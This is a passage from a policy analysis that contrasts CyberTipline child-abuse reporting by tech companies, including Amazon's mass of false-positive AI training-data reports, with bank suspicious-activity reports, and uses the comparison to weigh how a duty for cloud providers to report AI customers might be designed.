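### What a useful report contains

NCMEC calls a report a "referral" if it gives the police enough to act on. A referral usually includes details of the user, the images themselves and a possible location for the child or the offender. NCMEC calls a report "informational" if the company sent too little information, or if the image has gone viral and many people have already reported it.

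Small omissions can make a report useless. Police usually trace a user through an IP address, which identifies an internet connection. When many people share an address, police also need the port number to narrow the search to one of them. Several companies began including port numbers only in 2026. If a report gives no location, NCMEC can make it available to federal agencies but cannot send it to the police force where the crime happened.

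### What Stanford researchers found in 2024

In April 2024, the Stanford Internet Observatory published *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, a detailed study of the system by Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues. It draws on interviews with 66 people, including police officers, prosecutors, defence lawyers and staff of NCMEC and online platforms. The researchers also spent three days at NCMEC's headquarters, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*.

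Police said in interviews that they had far more reports than they could investigate. In 2023 the CyberTipline received 36.2 million reports of suspected child sexual exploitation. Most were about users abroad, but 908,762 went to the 61 regional task forces that investigate these crimes in the United States. One interviewee pointed out that a platform can detect and report a file in milliseconds, while the investigation that follows takes months.

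The researchers thought that the difficulty of deciding which reports to investigate first was a deeper problem than the number of reports. Two reports might each show that somebody had uploaded a single illegal image. One might lead nowhere and the other to a man who was abusing a child, but an officer couldn't tell from the reports which to open first. Platforms made this harder by leaving out important parts of the form or filling them in wrongly. Some also reported memes, which people had shared as jokes or in outrage, without ticking the box that marks them as memes.

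Automation made some reports slower to use even when they were accurate. After several court rulings, NCMEC stopped opening files unless the platform had confirmed that an employee had viewed them or that they were publicly available. Many police forces also decided that they needed a search warrant to look at files without that confirmation. A platform that skipped human review to save a little time therefore delayed the police by much longer. NCMEC and the police were also reluctant to tell platforms in general how to improve their reports, because they feared constitutional challenges.

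Estimates of the share of the task forces' reports that led to an arrest ranged from 5 to 7.6 per cent. That is close to the 4 per cent of SARs that drew an inquiry at the median large bank, but an arrest is a much more demanding test than an inquiry. One officer estimated that 3.8 per cent of his state's reports in 2022 had led to the rescue of a child or to contact with a child who was being blackmailed over sexual images. Most interviewees wanted to keep the system, and one official compared it to an emergency phone line, where nobody expects each call to end in a prosecution.

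### The 2025 figures

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports, slightly more than in 2024 but well below the 2023 total. Just over 300 companies sent almost all of them. NCMEC referred more than 18.8 million reports to the police and classed more than 4.5 million as informational. Report quality seems to have improved considerably since 2022, when NCMEC considered only 49 per cent of reports actionable. The comparison is rough because the two 2025 figures add up to more than the total received, and NCMEC does not explain why.

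In March 2026 NCMEC wrote to Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, describing the failings of eight companies, which had sent 81 per cent of the year's reports. The table draws on the committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*.

| Company | Reports in 2025 | Main complaints from NCMEC |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | nearly 11 million | Poor enticement and trafficking reports, duplicates |
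| TikTok | over 3.6 million | Much content unrelated to child exploitation |
| Amazon AI Services | over 1.1 million | No location or suspect in any report |
| Snapchat | over 752,000 | Too little information about chats |
| Discord | nearly 490,000 | Missing account details, unrelated adult and violent content |
| X.AI | over 135,000 | More than 90 per cent unusable when first sent |
| Grindr | over 111,000 | A location in only 4 per cent of reports |
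| Roblox | over 65,000 | Victims not identified, too few reports of sadistic groups |

These are NCMEC's own judgements. Meta (2026) told Grassley it was disappointed by the description of its reports, and NCMEC acknowledged that Meta had improved.

### Amazon's million reports

Amazon's record is especially relevant because the company owns Amazon Web Services (AWS), one of the largest cloud providers. But almost all of its 2025 reports of child sexual abuse material concerned files it had gathered from the public web to train its own AI models, rather than customers who rented its computers. AWS submitted far fewer reports than Amazon's AI projects did, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg investigation.

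Amazon scanned billions of files before training on them. Its software calculated a code called a hash from each file and compared it with the hashes of known abuse images. Some hashing systems give similar codes to similar pictures, so the operator must decide how close two codes must be to count as a match. Amazon deliberately chose a loose setting. It removed every matching file and reported it to NCMEC.

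The company's AI account sent 30,759 reports in 2024 and 1,098,047 in 2025, when it averaged about 3,000 a day. NCMEC told Bloomberg that it could do nothing with the 2025 reports because they gave almost no information about where the files came from, who had shared them or whether they were still online. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* adds that, according to her contacts at NCMEC, the reports included neither the files nor their hashes. The contacts also said that NCMEC learned only in January 2026 that many of the matches were false.

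Amazon at first replied that it had over-reported to avoid missing anything. It said that, because of how it obtained the data, it lacked the information needed to make a report actionable. A representative had also told NCMEC that Amazon had designed the system not to collect or keep information about the content or the user.

Amazon's staff then reviewed the matches, and Amazon (2026) told Grassley in an April letter that 99.60 per cent were false positives. Its annual report on its work against abuse material gives the same figure and allows a comparison with its other services.

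| Source of Amazon's 2025 reports | Reports sent | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| AI training data | 1,098,047 | 4,376 |
| Amazon Photos, its photo storage service | 21,437 | 21,437 |
| Everything else | 687 | 687 |
| Total | 1,120,171 | 26,500 |

(Subtracting the other entries from Amazon's totals gives the "everything else" row.)

The precision of the training-data reports was therefore 0.4 per cent, or one real image in every 251 reports. Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671, which would reduce the CyberTipline's total for the year to about 20.2 million. It also gave NCMEC web addresses for the confirmed images where it had them. This is hard to reconcile with its statement in January that it did not have the data for an actionable report, since at least some of what NCMEC needed evidently existed or could be recovered.

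NCMEC counted more than 12,000 training-data reports from other companies in 2025, about 1 per cent of Amazon's number. The NCMEC official in charge of the CyberTipline had earlier told Bloomberg that the other companies' reports came to "a handful" and contained enough detail to act on. If the 12,000 reports were mostly accurate, the other companies together found more abuse material in their data than Amazon did.

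The large volume of reports also misled the public about AI. None of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated images, but Amazon had ticked a box labelled "Generative AI" on them, and in mid-2025 the press took them as evidence that AI-generated abuse images were spreading rapidly. A press release for a Senate bill repeated the claim. Pfefferkorn attributes the confusion to the ambiguous box as well as to Amazon, because companies tick it for several different reasons and NCMEC had known this for about a year.

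### Why so many matches were wrong

Amazon's scan rarely flagged harmless files. If "billions" means at least two billion, it wrongly flagged at most about one in 1,800. But nearly all its matches were false because real abuse images were much rarer, at most about one in 450,000 files. The bank in the earlier example had the same problem, with 500 crimes among 100,000 alerts.

A loose setting made sense for cleaning the data, because wrongly deleting a harmless picture loses Amazon only one file out of billions. But Amazon used the same setting for reporting, where somebody at NCMEC or in the police may have to deal with each mistake. It could have deleted every match and reported only those that a person had confirmed. Amazon Photos also uses hash matching, but has people check the matches before it reports them.

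The labor required does not seem a good reason to skip that step. At one minute per image, reviewing all 1.1 million matches would have taken about 18,300 hours, or roughly a year's work for ten people.

Fear of liability may have contributed to Amazon's over-reporting. Techdirt, a technology blog, recalls that Stanford researchers had predicted over-reporting because the penalty for missing anything is severe. Amazon's wish not to miss anything also resembles the reasoning behind defensive SARs. Under the filing rule, even a small risk of a fine can lead a company to over-report when reports are automated. Suppose a report costs one cent and the company sees a one-in-10,000 chance of an $850,000 fine if it leaves out a real image. It would then report any match with more than about a 0.01 per cent chance of being real, far below the 0.4 per cent of Amazon's matches that turned out to be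 real.

However, Amazon Photos operates under the same law and did not flood NCMEC with reports. The law also did not require Amazon to search its training data, so Amazon would not have broken its duty to report if a stricter scan had missed an image. The main difference between the two services was whether a person looked at the matches.

### Reports that depend on judgment

Enticement and trafficking reports are closer to SARs than image matches are, because somebody has to interpret a conversation. NCMEC also found many of the worst problems in these reports. It complained about the consistency and quality of nearly 1.2 million of Meta's reports on these crimes, many of which the police could not pursue. It found similar faults in more than 143,900 of Snapchat's enticement reports. The police judged over 80 per cent of the Snapchat reports they gave feedback on to be unusable. That figure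 may not represent all of Snapchat's reports, since officers don't have to give feedback and may do so more often when they are annoyed.

After the REPORT Act made these reports compulsory, companies sent many more of them. This fits the idea that a duty based on judgment produces weak reports, but doesn't test it, because nobody has published figures on the quality of the voluntary reports companies sent before 2024. Shehan says those were often inadequate too.

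Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, shows that a company can report too much and too little at once. It told the Senate committee that it would change its reporting threshold to reduce unusable reports. But NCMEC complained that Roblox sent very few reports about groups that push children to harm themselves, compared with the number the public sent about the same platform. TD similarly filed routine reports while leaving business unexamined.

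Publicity can also change when companies choose to report users to the police. A shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026 raised questions about how OpenAI had handled a Canadian user beforehand, and the company then revised its rules for referring users to the police.

### What made the companies improve

By August 2026 NCMEC was reporting substantial improvement at all eight companies, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. Amazon now has people confirm matches from the public web before it reports them, and includes the files and their web addresses. X.AI and Grindr have resubmitted old reports with the missing locations, and TikTok has reduced its reports of irrelevant content.

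The committee credits the improvement to its chairman, who had written to the companies in April. NCMEC supports that account, but some of the improvement came earlier. X.AI had begun to fix its reports after NCMEC raised the problem in 2025 with X Corp., which runs the social network X, and NCMEC had noticed better reports from Amazon and Grindr in the first months of 2026. In each case, somebody seems to have identified a specific fault and embarrassed the company responsible. None of these accounts mentions a fine or shows whether the better reports have led to more arrests or rescues.

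NCMEC could do this because it classifies reports by whether they are usable and publishes a list of companies whose reports mostly lack a location. The list includes Amazon, even though Amazon gives NCMEC money and has a seat on its board. FinCEN does nothing comparable for banks, and no public list shows which banks file SARs that investigators can't use.

### Fear, automation and missing fields

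Defensive filing explains less about CyberTipline reports than about SARs. The law does not require providers to run a programme for detecting abuse, so no regulator can fine them for a deficient one, and even the highest fine for repeatedly failing to report is small for a company like Meta. Several companies did not behave as though they feared fines. TikTok told NCMEC that it had other priorities and could not say when it would stop sending irrelevant content. The share of Grindr's reports that included a location fell from 35 per cent in 2024 to 4 per cent in 2025, just after Congress had raised the fines, when a company afraid of them would presumably have sent more detail.

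Indifference is a better explanation in these cases. The law requires companies to report but doesn't require the reports to be good, and software lets a company comply with almost no effort. A bank has to explain its suspicion in each SAR, so it cannot file a million nearly empty forms. But it can complete every field about the landscaper, write a clear narrative and still not believe he did anything wrong.

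The two systems also differ in what the filer can check. NCMEC's analysts look at an image at least three times before adding its hash to the list they share with companies, which held more than 12.1 million hashes at the end of 2025. A company that finds a match can have someone compare the pictures, and if they are the same, the file is evidence of a crime. The landscaper's deposits prove nothing until somebody finds out where the cash came from. Suspicious computing is at least as hard to judge, because there is no list of known dangerous training runs to compare a customer's against, and the provider often cannot see what the chips are doing. Amazon could have people look at the pictures and discover that 99.6 per cent of its reports were wrong, but a cloud provider could not check its suspicions about a customer that way.

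## Whether cloud providers would overfile, and which rules would prevent it

Cloud providers have never had to report AI customers to the government on suspicion, so they have no filing record to examine. We can only check whether they share the conditions that led banks to file when in doubt. The table's facts about banks and providers mostly come from documents. We inferred the effects on filing from banks' behaviour and from the filing rule. Under that rule, a firm reports when the probability of wrongdoing exceeds c / (q × F), the extra cost of filing divided by the expected fine.

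| Condition | Banks | Cloud providers | Likely effect on overfiling | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties | Huge for failed programmes, small for one missed report | Up to twice the contract's value under the 2024 proposal | More | Legal texts, no cases yet |
| Cost of a report | Mostly spent before the decision to file | Low if billing data is enough | More | Inference |
| Number of customers | Millions | Very few large ones, many small ones | Less above a high threshold | Forecasts from 2025 |
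| Rarity of wrongdoing | Rare | Probably very rare, rate unknown | Unclear | Inference |
| What the firm can see | Every payment | Chips and hours, rarely the code | More | Industry and researchers agree |
| Examination | Regular | None comparable | Less at first | Evidence from banks |
| Safe harbour | Broad | None proposed | Less | Inference |
| Cost of losing the customer | Usually small | Enormous for the largest | Less for large customers | A few bank cases |

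### Penalties and the chance of discovery

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal set higher maximum fines for one missed report than banks face, and the chance that a missed report is discovered, q, may also be higher. Successful laundering usually goes unnoticed, but a serious cyberattack would prompt an investigation, and billing records could show who had rented the chips. Raising q from 0.1 to 0.5 would cut the filing threshold by four-fifths. Takáts's advice to lower fines as the harm grows therefore matters more here than in banking, although legislators who fear a catastrophe are likely to raise them instead.

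No cloud provider has yet seen a competitor punished for a missed report. If providers react as banks did to the Bank of Boston and AmSouth cases, they might report too little until the first large penalty and too much afterwards.

### Few large customers and an unknown amount of wrongdoing

Very few customers need computing on the largest scale. In a 2023 comment to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan estimated that fewer than a dozen organisations trained models on the scale of 10²⁶ operations. Even if a provider had 20 such customers and reported them all out of caution, officials could still read every report. Defensive filing does much more damage when a rule also covers thousands of smaller customers.

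When wrongdoing is rare, a weak warning sign is less likely to indicate it, so a firm has less reason to report the sign. In Takáts's model, it therefore takes a higher fine to make banks report everything when laundering is rarer. But if a provider files anyway, a smaller share of its reports will concern real wrongdoing.

Cloud providers also have almost no confirmed cases to learn from, whereas banks have decades of convictions. A provider's compliance officer may therefore be unable to tell a 1 per cent risk from a 0.01 per cent one. If she fears a fine for failing to report, she will probably assume the higher risk and file.

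### What providers can see

Providers can often tell what kind of work their chips are doing without reading the customer's code. Training needs many chips with fast connections between them and sends little data out of the cluster. Serving a finished model to the public sends a steady stream of data to many addresses, and the traffic may fall at night. Heim and Egan suggest using such signs to find very large training runs, but they call this early research. Newer training methods in which a model generates a lot of output may also be harder to distinguish from serving.

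None of these signs shows what a model is for. A model that designs vaccines and one that designs toxins could use the same number of chips in the same pattern. The Commerce Department proposed making providers report on customers' training and cybersecurity practices, but in CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), several technology trade groups said providers do not readily have this information. The groups were lobbying against the requirement, but Egan and Heim, who favour regulation, also think customers' stated purposes are hard to verify.

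This condition is the clearest reason to expect overfiling. The landscaper's bank could settle its doubts about the trucks by asking for a bill of sale. A provider can ask a customer what it is training but usually can't check the answer, so many of its doubts would remain.

### Examiners and legal protection

Egan and Heim found no established body that polices access to cloud computing as regulators police banks. They suggest spot checks and rewards for employees who report violations. Rewards would help expose a provider that ignored its duties. But an employee who disagreed with a decision not to file would also have a financial reason to report it, which could give providers the same fear that regular examinations create in banks. Inspections led Italian banks to file more reports, though not clearly worse ones.

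Cloud providers lack the legal protection that banks have for reporting. In its letter, CCIA said that the Stored Communications Act prohibits providers from disclosing customer records without legal process, and asked the department to explain how its proposal fitted with that law. SIIA (2024), another trade group, argued that the proposal was inconsistent with the law. If SIIA was right, a provider could have faced a penalty for not reporting and a lawsuit for reporting.

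Fear of lawsuits would reduce defensive reports, but it would also deter justified ones. A safe harbour narrower than the banks' could protect every report that the rule requires and any other report that the provider has reasonable grounds to make. It would not protect groundless reports, whereas the text of the banks' safe harbour has no such limit.

### The commercial cost of reporting a large customer

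For a large customer, the cost of preparing a report matters much less than the risk of losing the contract. Suppose a provider earns a 30 per cent profit on a $50 million contract and thinks that reporting the customer brings a 5 per cent chance of losing the contract. The expected loss from reporting is $750,000. If the fine for not reporting a guilty customer is twice the contract's value and the chance of discovery is 10 per cent, the expected fine is $10 million. The provider should then report when the probability of wrongdoing is above 7.5 per cent.

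The contract's size cancels out, because the lost profit and the fine both grow with it. The chance that a report drives the customer away matters far more:

| Chance that a report loses the customer | Filing threshold |
|---|---|
| Almost none | Close to zero |
| 5% | 7.5% |
| 50% | 75% |
| Above 67% | Never files |

Keeping reports secret from customers would therefore push providers to overfile, while disclosing them would discourage filing. Reports may be hard to keep secret, since a customer might guess the reason if its provider suddenly asks detailed questions about a training run. Heim and Egan also note that developers often get large clusters through strategic partnerships, such as OpenAI's with Microsoft. A provider in such a partnership would have to report its own partner.

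The UBS and TD Bank cases support this concern but don't show how large the problem is. If providers had to report based on suspicion and faced heavy fines, they would probably file too many reports on small customers and too few on the largest.

### An objective trigger at 10²⁶ operations

A duty to report every training run above a set amount of computing would produce very few reports. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H200's peak 16-bit speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. Finishing it in 100 days would require about 29,000 chips. The run would cost about $350 million at $5 per chip-hour, the price Heim and Egan used in 2023, and about $140 million at $2.

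*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models will have passed this level. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) makes a similar forecast with a different method.

| Date | Kumar and Manning, median and 90% range | Epoch AI, median |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 24 (12 to 38) | about 30 |
| End of 2028 | 81 (45 to 148) | – |
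| Start of 2030 | – | over 200 |

These totals are cumulative. Kumar and Manning's medians imply about 17 new models in 2026 and 34 in 2028, so one official could read a report on each. Cloud providers would report even fewer, since some developers train in their own data centres.

The forecasts leave out some runs a rule might cover, because they count only publicly known models and Epoch AI treats a model and the versions a developer later builds on it as one. The definition of the trigger could matter even more. Kumar and Manning assume that 60 per cent of AI computing in 2026 goes to uses other than training released models, such as experiments and serving customers. A company that runs a chatbot on 29,000 chips for 100 days uses as much computing as the training run above. A trigger based on all rented computing would cover that company, but one based on training would not.

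### A duty to report anyone who "may" be dangerous

A vaguer trigger would produce many more reports. Commerce's proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (BIS, 2024), came close to having one because it covered deals that only "could" lead to a dangerous model. The final technical conditions would have narrowed the trigger, but companies had to comment on the proposal without seeing them.

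The proposal drew 522 comments, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). USCBC, which represents American companies that do business with China, objected that providers could not feasibly know what a transaction "could result in". The software trade group BSA asked the department to require reports only above a large, defined amount of computing, such as 10²⁶ operations. Companies prefer rules that require fewer reports, but a measurable threshold would also remove much of their reason to file defensively.

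Suppose an invented provider has 4,000 customers who rent AI chips, four of whom are developing something harmful. Its checks divide them into three groups:

| What the checks show | Customers | Harmful | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear warning signs, such as forged documents | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Something unexplained, such as unclear funding | 400 | 1 | 0.25% |
| Nothing unusual | 3,580 | 1 | 0.03% |

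The law requires the provider to report any customer who "may" be developing harmful capabilities. It cannot defend itself by saying that it thought harm unlikely, because an unlikely harm is still one that may happen. A report costs $2,000 more than closing the case, and the chance of discovery is again 10 per cent. If reports are secret and cost the provider no business, its choice depends on the fine:

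| Fine | Filing threshold | Reports | Harmful customers reported | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 2% | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| $10 million | 0.2% | 420 | 3 | 0.7% |
| $100 million | 0.02% | 4,000 | 4 | 0.1% |

Ten such providers would send 4,200 reports under the $10 million fine and 40,000 under the $100 million one. An agency with 20 analysts who each spent a week on a report could examine about 900 a year.

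Suppose instead that the law requires a report only above a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and that two of the provider's customers exceed it. The provider sends two reports, however large the fine is. But all four harmful customers may be below the threshold, and then the agency would receive no reports about them.

### What an objective trigger misses

Some dangerous uses need little computing. CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that criminals were already using Llama 2, which Meta had released publicly. They did not have to train a large model, so a duty to report training would not have covered them. Egan and Heim mention existing models that raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons without needing massive computing.

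Better methods also reduce the computing needed for a given capability. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes this and recommends compute thresholds mainly as an initial filter for deciding which models need closer attention. If the computing needed fell to a third of its previous level each year, a capability that takes 29,000 chips for 100 days now would take about 3,200 chips for the same 100 days two years later. A fixed limit would then miss it, while covering a growing number of large models that may be harmless.

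Customers can also evade a limit. Splitting one run between distant data centres is difficult because the chips have to exchange data quickly. It may be easier to train for 50 days with one provider, then copy the unfinished model to another and continue there, so that each provider sees only half of the 10²⁶ operations. Heim and Egan suggest that providers compare customers who approach the limit, using a cryptographic method that reveals only the customers they have in common. They also want providers to tell the government every six months how much computing they sell to each region, which could reveal a sudden rise in use just below the limit.

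Takáts explains that the United States introduced SARs in 1996 because launderers knew the rule for cash reports and could work around it. Suspicion was meant to be a vaguer standard, so that launderers could not be sure what would be reported. A cloud reporting rule that replaced suspicion with a numerical threshold would have the same weakness as the cash rule, because customers could learn the threshold and work around it.

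### Providers that report too little or refuse customers

A provider might treat applying the limit as its only responsibility. If a customer rents 20,000 chips and gives a false address, the provider can ignore the address and still comply with a rule that depends only on the amount of computing. Heim and Egan warn that companies sometimes do only what the law literally requires, partly because directors have a duty to pursue profit.

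Providers could also avoid reporting by refusing business. Banks dropped whole categories of customer they considered risky, and a provider could do the same to small foreign developers, who bring in little money and are hard to check. The government would lose sight of these customers if they moved to a foreign provider. Heim and Egan also think strict rules for American companies could encourage them to transfer their overseas data centres to foreign owners.

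No evidence shows how common any of this would be. But the filing rule and the bank cases both suggest that regulators should worry about underfiling as well as overfiling, especially when a provider gets much of its revenue from a few customers.

### Seven ways to design the duty

Each design below changes a different part of the filing decision.

| Design | What it changes | Evidence from banking |
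|---|---|---|
| Objective trigger | Removes the judgement | Easy to check, but customers split cash and agencies open few CTRs |
| Protection for reasoned decisions not to file | Lowers the fine for an honest mistake | Examiners' manual promises it, yet banks still report pressure |
| Penalties for failed programmes only | Removes the fine for one missed report | Proposed in 2026, no results |
| Reporting fee | Raises the cost of filing | None, only Takáts's model |
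| Required fields | Makes reports usable and slightly dearer | Italian risk ratings, with mixed results |
| Feedback to filers | Improves the estimate of risk | Banks receive very little |
| Limit set by agency capacity | Restricts how many reports arrive | Indirect, from Italy's backlog |

With **objective triggers**, a regulator can check compliance without second-guessing anyone. A provider gains nothing by sending extra reports, because its bills show whether it owed one. The main weakness of these triggers is that they miss projects small or divided enough to stay below the limit. Regulators would also have to avoid requiring repeat reports that contain nothing new, which can build up, as banks' 90-day follow-up SARs show. In *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024), which concerned a separate proposal for AI developers, the trade group CCIA asked that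 companies be able to confirm that a reported model or cluster was still operating instead of describing it again.

**Protection for reasoned decisions** deals more directly with the fear behind defensive filing. The provider would record what it knew, what it asked and why it did not file, and a regulator could punish it only if the decision was unreasonable at the time. In the invented example, if this cut the expected penalty for an honest mistake from $10 million to $500,000, the reporting threshold would rise to 4 per cent and the provider would report only the 20 customers with clear warning signs. However, the provider might write elaborate excuses for profitable customers. Keeping the record must also take less work than filing a report, or the provider will still tend to file. The bank examiners' manual already contains a similar promise, and banks still file defensively, so the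 protection would probably have to be in the law itself to reassure providers.

**Penalising only failed programmes** would let a regulator punish a provider for not checking its customers without punishing it for misjudging one of them. This would separate checking from judging, which Takáts's single fine has to encourage together. A regulator could test the checks by posing as a customer with a false identity. However, regulators judge banks' programmes partly by the reports they missed, and a missed report could count more heavily against a cloud provider. A bank with millions of customers can call one missed criminal an isolated error, but a provider that misses one of its five customers above the limit has missed a fifth of them.

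**Reporting fees** would discourage weak reports at little cost to the government. A $3,000 fee would raise the cost of a report in the example to $5,000. Under the $10 million fine, the reporting threshold would rise from 0.2 to 0.5 per cent, and the provider would stop reporting the 400 customers with something unexplained. But one of those customers is harmful and would go unreported, and a fee also penalises a provider for a useful warning. The fee would hardly affect decisions about a $50 million customer, because the possible loss of the contract matters far more. Fees make no sense for reports required by an objective trigger, because the provider must send them.

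**Required fields** could prevent nearly empty reports like those some technology companies sent to the CyberTipline. The form could reject any report that didn't state who owns the customer, the number of chips, the dates and the reason for concern. It should not require facts the provider cannot find out, such as the customer's security practices, because the provider would have to guess. An estimate of the probability of harm would help officials decide what to read first, although a nervous provider might inflate it, as Italian banks may have done after inspections.

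**Feedback** is more practical for cloud reports than for SARs if there are few cloud reports. An agency that received 50 a year could discuss each one with the provider, and NCMEC's complaints to technology companies show that specific criticism can improve reports within months. But feedback would not remove the fear of a fine, and the agency might have to keep the outcome of an investigation secret. The agency would also need to know what it wanted from the reports. CSET advised BIS to explain more clearly why it wanted to monitor AI training, and to limit its rules for now to identifying customers.

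**Limits set by agency capacity** would ensure that somebody reads each report. One such limit would tie the reporting trigger to the largest existing model instead of a fixed number. Kumar and Manning estimate that about 14 to 16 new models a year would fall within a factor of ten of the largest one from 2025 to 2028. This would help prevent a backlog like the one in Italy. But the limit would rise as the largest models grew, and could exclude models that were dangerous enough to report a year earlier. A hard cap on suspicion reports would be worse, because a provider might use up its allowance before it found the customer it most needed to report.

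The designs can be combined. Suppose the invented provider must report its two customers above 10²⁶ operations, and must also report smaller customers when it has specific evidence of harm, with protection for reasoned decisions not to file. It would send about 22 reports instead of 420 and still identify two of the four harmful customers. The broad duty would identify a third but require 398 more reports. Whether the extra reports are worthwhile depends on how much harm the third customer could do and whether anyone would have time to read the report about that customer.
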